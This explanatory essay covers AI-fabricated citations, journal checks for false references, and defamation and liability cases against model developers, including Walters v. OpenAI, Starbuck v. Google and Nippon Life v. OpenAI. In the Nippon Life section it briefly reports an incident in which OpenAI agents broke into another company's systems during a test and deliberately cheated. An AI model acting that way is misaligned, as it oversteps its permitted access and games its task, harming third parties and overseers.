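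Retraction tells readers not to rely on a paper, but the scholars whose names appear on invented works may never hear of it. The editors of *Disability Studies Quarterly* wrote to all six scholars affected at their journal. One of them, Harvard historian of science Sarah Richardson, praised the editor's "exceptionally thoughtful and caring manner" in Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026). She suspects that most hallucinated citations are never discovered. Telling these scholars takes an editor a few emails and could help uncover other fabrications, since they know best what they haven't written. The journal's own investigation began with a complaint from a scholar credited with a work they hadn't written.

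### Checks before publication

Editors could avoid most of this work by finding false references before they publish a paper. Topaz's group recommends automatic checks of every submission and a search of papers already in print.

The program that Bienz and colleagues used for such a check extracts the text of a paper, finds the bibliography and splits it into separate entries. It identifies each entry's title, authors and venue, then searches sources such as arXiv, Crossref and Google Books. It flags every entry without a perfect match, and a person then looks for typing errors, searches the web and, if necessary, opens the cited volume at the cited page. The program contains no AI, partly because conferences often forbid reviewers to use AI.

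Papers often have 30 to 100 or more references, and the program typically leaves 5 to 10 of them for a person to check. That is manageable for one paper, but if arXiv's submissions are similar, 30,000 a month would leave its staff with 150,000 to 300,000 references to check.

It makes more sense to give that work to the authors, who should already have the sources. A journal could send back the list of unmatched references and ask for a DOI or a copy of each work, as Bienz and colleagues suggest for sources that are hard to find. An honest author with an obscure source could answer in minutes. *Disability Studies Quarterly* now requires DOI links wherever they are available so that its copy editors can check them. The copy editors will have to compare each linked page with the reference, because invented references often carry another paper's DOI.

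Checking citations at submission is also not enough. All six false citations in that journal's article entered during revision, so editors should check them again before publication.

Some journals are trying to keep authors from using chatbots for references. RheumNow describes a publishing policy under which authors must not use AI to generate or even format references and should use ordinary reference managers instead. A reference manager won't make up a paper, but it can import a counterfeit record from Google Scholar. Editors will also find it hard to tell how an author formatted a correct reference, so the rule may mainly serve to leave authors without an excuse when a reference turns out to be false.

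None of these checks shows whether a source supports the claim it is cited for. An author whose reference fails could replace it with any real paper on the topic, and the software would accept it. Journals would then publish fewer fabricated citations and perhaps more citations to real papers that the citing author never read.

### One false reference or five

Topaz argues that editors should not treat a paper with one unverifiable reference the same way as a paper with five or more. Most of the affected papers in the PNAS audit had one or two such references.

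An example with invented numbers shows why the number of false references in a paper matters. Suppose one author in five never checks references and the rest are careful. Careful authors let a single false reference through in one paper in 100, and five or more in one paper in 10,000. Authors who never check let a single false reference through in one paper in 10, and five or more in one paper in 50. If an editor finds a single false reference in a paper, the chance that its author never checks is about 71%. If she finds five or more, the chance is 98%.

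An editor who finds one false reference has good reason to check the rest of the list and ask the author where the reference came from. If the author can explain it and everything else is in order, a correction should be enough. If she finds five, she has reason to doubt the whole paper and should also ask to see the data. arXiv's announced penalty is the same in both cases, but because arXiv requires incontrovertible evidence, its moderators may in practice mostly ban authors with several false references.

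The number of false references is only a rough guide to how serious the problem is. Five among 300 in a long review could come from one bad batch, while five among 17 are nearly a third of the list. A single invented trial that supports a treatment recommendation is worse than several invented papers cited to show interest in the topic. Topaz's group has begun to study this with a grant of just under $250,000 from the US health department. The researchers are screening up to 12 million medical papers, and experts will grade how much several hundred of the fabricated references affect the papers that cite them.

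## Whether the developer of the model is responsible

Lawyers and authors are responsible for invented sources because they put their names on a document and had a duty to check it, but this does not rule out the developer of the model also being responsible. Judge Failla would have had the same reasons to punish Feldman if the companies behind his AI tools had also been careless. She did not have to consider those companies because they were not parties to the case.

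A duty to check also covers only some users. Someone who asks a chatbot about a new neighbour has no professional duty to check the answer, and the neighbour, whom a false answer could harm most, may never see it.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The ABA Journal reports that ChatGPT first responded that it could not open his link. After more prompts, it produced a summary that falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. According to Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host*, Walters alleged that ChatGPT also wrote a fake complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, with him as the defendant. Riehl found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false and never published it.

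Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, which is roughly the communication of a false statement that damages someone's reputation. Judge Tracie Cason, of a Georgia trial court, first let the case go ahead without explaining why, as MediaPost's *OpenAI Must Face Libel Suit Over Chatbot Fabrication, Judge Rules* reports. In May 2025, after the two sides had gathered evidence, she ruled for OpenAI. Eric Goldman's blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her reasons, any of which would have been a serious obstacle for Walters:

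- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. He had seen the warnings, knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and was asking about a lawsuit more recent than its training data.
- Walters had not shown fault. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently, and he left unanswered an expert's testimony that OpenAI's efforts against hallucination led the industry.
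- Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damage.

The warnings helped OpenAI, but Walters tried to use them against it. He argued that no defendant could have shown "more awareness that it was circulating false information", as Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports. Cason replied that a publisher is not negligent just because it knows it can make mistakes, since such a rule would make it liable for every mistake, however careful it was.

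A middle position is to ask whether the developer passed up a reasonable precaution. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* describes an outside brief that proposed requiring the plaintiff to identify an alternative design that would have prevented the false output. In Walters's case, ChatGPT first answered, correctly, that it could not open the link, and a design that kept to that answer would have prevented the false output. A check that the cited lawsuit existed would not have helped him, because the lawsuit was real.

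AEI, a Washington think tank, argues that the outcome encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. It had earlier compared OpenAI's defence to a case about a magazine parody that no reasonable reader could have taken literally. The comparison is weak, since readers of a parody know that the whole thing is a joke, whereas people use a chatbot because they expect most of its answers to be true.

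The decision offers little guidance on cases involving less sceptical readers. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, points out that Judge Cason gave significant weight to Riehl's familiarity with ChatGPT but did not set a general test for what a reasonable AI user believes.

### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025. He alleges that its models produced false claims that he had committed sexual assault, taken part in the 2021 Capitol riot and shot a man in the leg, along with invented sources for these claims. Judge Meghan Adams refused to dismiss the case on 24 July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). At that stage a Delaware judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks only whether he could conceivably win, so the ruling is not a finding that Google did anything wrong.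 Google does not contend that the statements are true, and for its motion to dismiss it assumed that AI output can be defamatory.

Google argued that its warnings meant no reasonable person would rely on the answers. Adams postponed deciding this because she had no evidence of which warnings users saw. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from *Walters*, does not require the recipient to have believed the statement. Starbuck says two people approached him about things Google's AI had told them. He has not named them, and his lawyer accepted that identifying them could be a problem.

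As a public figure, Starbuck must prove *actual malice*, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, he must prove this about the people at the company responsible for the statement, and a model's own state of mind, if it has one, is not enough.

His best argument is that he had warned Google. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, exchanged emails with a Google employee, and sent notices to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes Google's response that his claims mostly concerned hallucinations it had addressed in 2023 in Bard, its earlier chatbot. But all 22 statements he is suing over date from 14 August 2025 or later. Adams had not seen the notices, so she could not tell whether they mentioned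 the same accusations.

Starbuck also relies on the model's supposed admissions that it had a "deliberate, engineered bias" and had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the output of a system that, by his own account, constantly produces falsehoods about him. The objection is a good one, because a model can invent a precise number like this. Adams accepted only that the admissions might be true.

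She added that fabricating sources can support a finding of actual malice. That reasoning makes sense for journalists, who know when they have made up a source, but it applies poorly to a language model, which can invent a news article without any of the developer's employees knowing. An invented source would be good evidence against Google if the company had learned that its model was inventing articles about Starbuck and let it continue.

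### Google's withdrawal of Gemma

Senator Marsha Blackburn's complaint about Gemma, a Google model, never reached a court. eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* reports that she wrote to Google about Gemma's answer when asked whether anyone had accused her of rape. She said that it described sexual misconduct during a 1987 campaign and linked to news articles that did not exist. Business Ghana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio* quotes her letter, in which she wrote that the links led to error pages and unrelated articles and that even the campaign year was wrong.

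In late 2025 Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models. According to Outlook Business' *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, Google explained that people who were not developers had been asking factual questions of a model meant for developers, who could still use it through Google's programming interface. Google was arguing that the wrong people had relied on Gemma for facts, and did not admit fault. *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), from Senator Blackburn's office, says that Google had called hallucinations unavoidable in all language models, and that the senator rejected both this claim and the idea that removing Gemma from one site was enough.

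She was right that the removal was limited. Hallucination in general may be hard to eliminate, but a company can have the model test each link before displaying it, as Rao and colleagues did. This test would have caught the error pages but not the links to unrelated articles.

### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

In March, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI over the conduct of Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024. When she wanted to reopen the case a year later, her lawyer told her she could not. The complaint alleges that she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, that ChatGPT concluded he was, and that she fired him and used ChatGPT to draft dozens of filings. The Japan News' *Nippon Life Insurance's U.S. Arm Sues OpenAI Over Legal Assistance* (2026) reports that Nippon wants $10.3 million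 and an end to ChatGPT's legal services.

One of Dela Torre's court filings cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that does not exist. The cited page falls inside a decision about overtime pay. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, ChatGPT gave the same volume, page and year. Nippon treats this as a sign that ChatGPT was the source, and it probably was, but a chatbot with web search might also have found the citation in that filing.

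A judge had already found that the settlement was valid and that second thoughts were no reason to reopen the case. Nippon Life's suit against OpenAI was still pending on 9 October 2026, according to *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), so the allegations about what ChatGPT did and the question of OpenAI's liability were undecided.

Nippon claims that OpenAI practised law without a licence, helped Dela Torre abuse the legal process, and induced her to break the settlement. The last claim requires knowledge of the contract and intentional inducement, so what a model can intend matters. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT is "not a 'person,' but a tool" that predicts words, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dismissal Motion Says ChatGPT Is Mere Tool, Not Attorney* (2026) reports, and that the model cannot have the necessary knowledge or intent.

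Nippon replies that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT. It alleges that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's chats because the company monitors conversations. Kalish reports that Nippon also cites OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into another company's systems during a test. OpenAI described those agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal and as deliberately cheating. This is awkward for a company that calls ChatGPT a mere predictor of words, but it proves little about Dela Torre's chats, because the agents were pursuing a different task a year and a half later. The monitoring argument is more relevant, though software can scan millions of messages without any employee learning about her settlement.

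The invented case is only a small part of the dispute, since Nippon would have had to answer dozens of filings even if every citation had been correct. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the underlying problem is the product's design, which did nothing to stop it from moving from legal information to legal advice, and that neither accuracy nor disclaimers would fix this.

OpenAI's defence also relies on its warnings. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* describes OpenAI's argument that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and that Dela Torre is responsible for what she filed. Those terms may defeat a claim by Dela Torre, but they are much less useful against Nippon, which never agreed to them and never relied on ChatGPT.

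### Fault without intention

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argue in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that liability should not depend on what a model intends. If it did, a company could escape responsibility by giving a person's work to a program that has no intentions. They would judge the program's behaviour by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and apply those standards to the people who design, deploy and use it. They compare a model that defames someone to a defective product. They also argue that the reason for the actual malice rule, which is to keep fear of lawsuits from silencing people, does not apply to programs because programs cannot be afraid.

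A developer facing a lawsuit for every error might make its model refuse to discuss any living person, including politicians whom voters need to know about. An objective standard also needs a benchmark, and Goldman points out that a company as large as OpenAI practically sets the industry's standard itself. For invented sources, a court could instead ask whether the developer had used an available check and what that check would have cost.

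Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who introduced the term "careless speech", propose a broader remedy in *Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?* (2024). They find that existing European law imposes only limited truth-related duties, mostly in particular sectors, and argue that providers should have a duty to align their models with the truth through open, democratic processes. Such a duty would cover errors too small for anyone to sue over, such as an invented co-author. However, a duty to cite only real sources would still allow a model to cite sources that don't support its claims.

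In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that a developer can be liable if someone tells it that its model is producing a particular false accusation and it does not take reasonable steps to block it. The notice makes someone at the company aware of the accusation, so even a public figure may be able to prove actual malice. Volokh also allows for negligence claims by private individuals, for example when a company fails to check quotations that its model produces.

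A notice works best when the model keeps producing the same false statement. Starbuck's complaint lists many different accusations, from a fictitious ex-wife's allegations to a shooting, and blocking one would not have stopped the others. Blocking his name entirely would have stopped them, but if developers blocked names in response to complaints, a politician could use false complaints to remove true information about himself.

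The opposing view is that clear warnings and users' ability to check citations should limit the developer's liability. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy. The user knows what the answer is for, and looking up a case takes much less effort than eliminating every hallucination. Strict liability could also deprive people who can't afford a lawyer of a useful tool.

A warning under every answer appears beside real and invented references alike, so it can make readers more cautious but doesn't help them tell which references are false. A label that appeared only on sources the system had failed to find would be far more useful, and a developer that provided one would have a much better claim to have warned its users.

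### A lawyer, a litigant and a person falsely accused

The case for limiting the developer's liability is strongest when a lawyer files a chatbot's citation unread. He has a duty to read the case, he has heard of *Mata*, and he can use a legal database. Under an objective standard, the developer might still be at fault for a careless design, but the lawyer's own carelessness should defeat or greatly reduce any claim he made against it. A duty of truthfulness would still apply, but a regulator would be better suited than the lawyer to enforce it. Notifying the developer of a fake case does little here, because blocking the model from citing *Varghese* doesn't prevent it from inventing another case. The opposing lawyer, who accepted no terms and did nothing careless, can ask the court to make the filer pay, and needs the developer only if the filer has no money.

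A self-represented litigant has the same duty to the court as a lawyer but is less able to meet it, and she may be using the chatbot because she has nobody to ask. OpenAI says that ChatGPT advances access to justice, so the company can foresee that people without lawyers will rely on it. An objective standard could therefore require OpenAI to look up each case before displaying it, or to say that the case could not be found. A duty of truthfulness would give the same result for the invented case, *Carr*. Neither would do much about Dela Torre's main mistake, trying to reopen a settled case, because a hopeless motion can cite only real decisions. Notice would usually come too late to help a self-represented litigant, since the developer would hear about the invented case only after she had filed it.

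The person falsely accused has the strongest claim against the developer. He has agreed to nothing, and he can't check an answer he hasn't seen. Warnings matter in his case only if they stop readers from believing the accusation, and they are less likely to do so when the answer cites an invented source. A reader who knows that chatbots make mistakes may still believe an accusation that comes with a newspaper's name, a headline and a date. If the link is dead, she may assume that the newspaper has taken the article down.

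Volokh's rule would protect someone from false answers about him once he had complained, but he has to find out about them first. Starbuck, a public figure with a large following, could find out. A job applicant whose prospective employer asks a chatbot about him probably won't, and he may lose the job without learning why. A duty of truthfulness or reasonable care would apply from the first false answer, so the developer would have a reason to check that a cited article exists before showing the employer a link to it.
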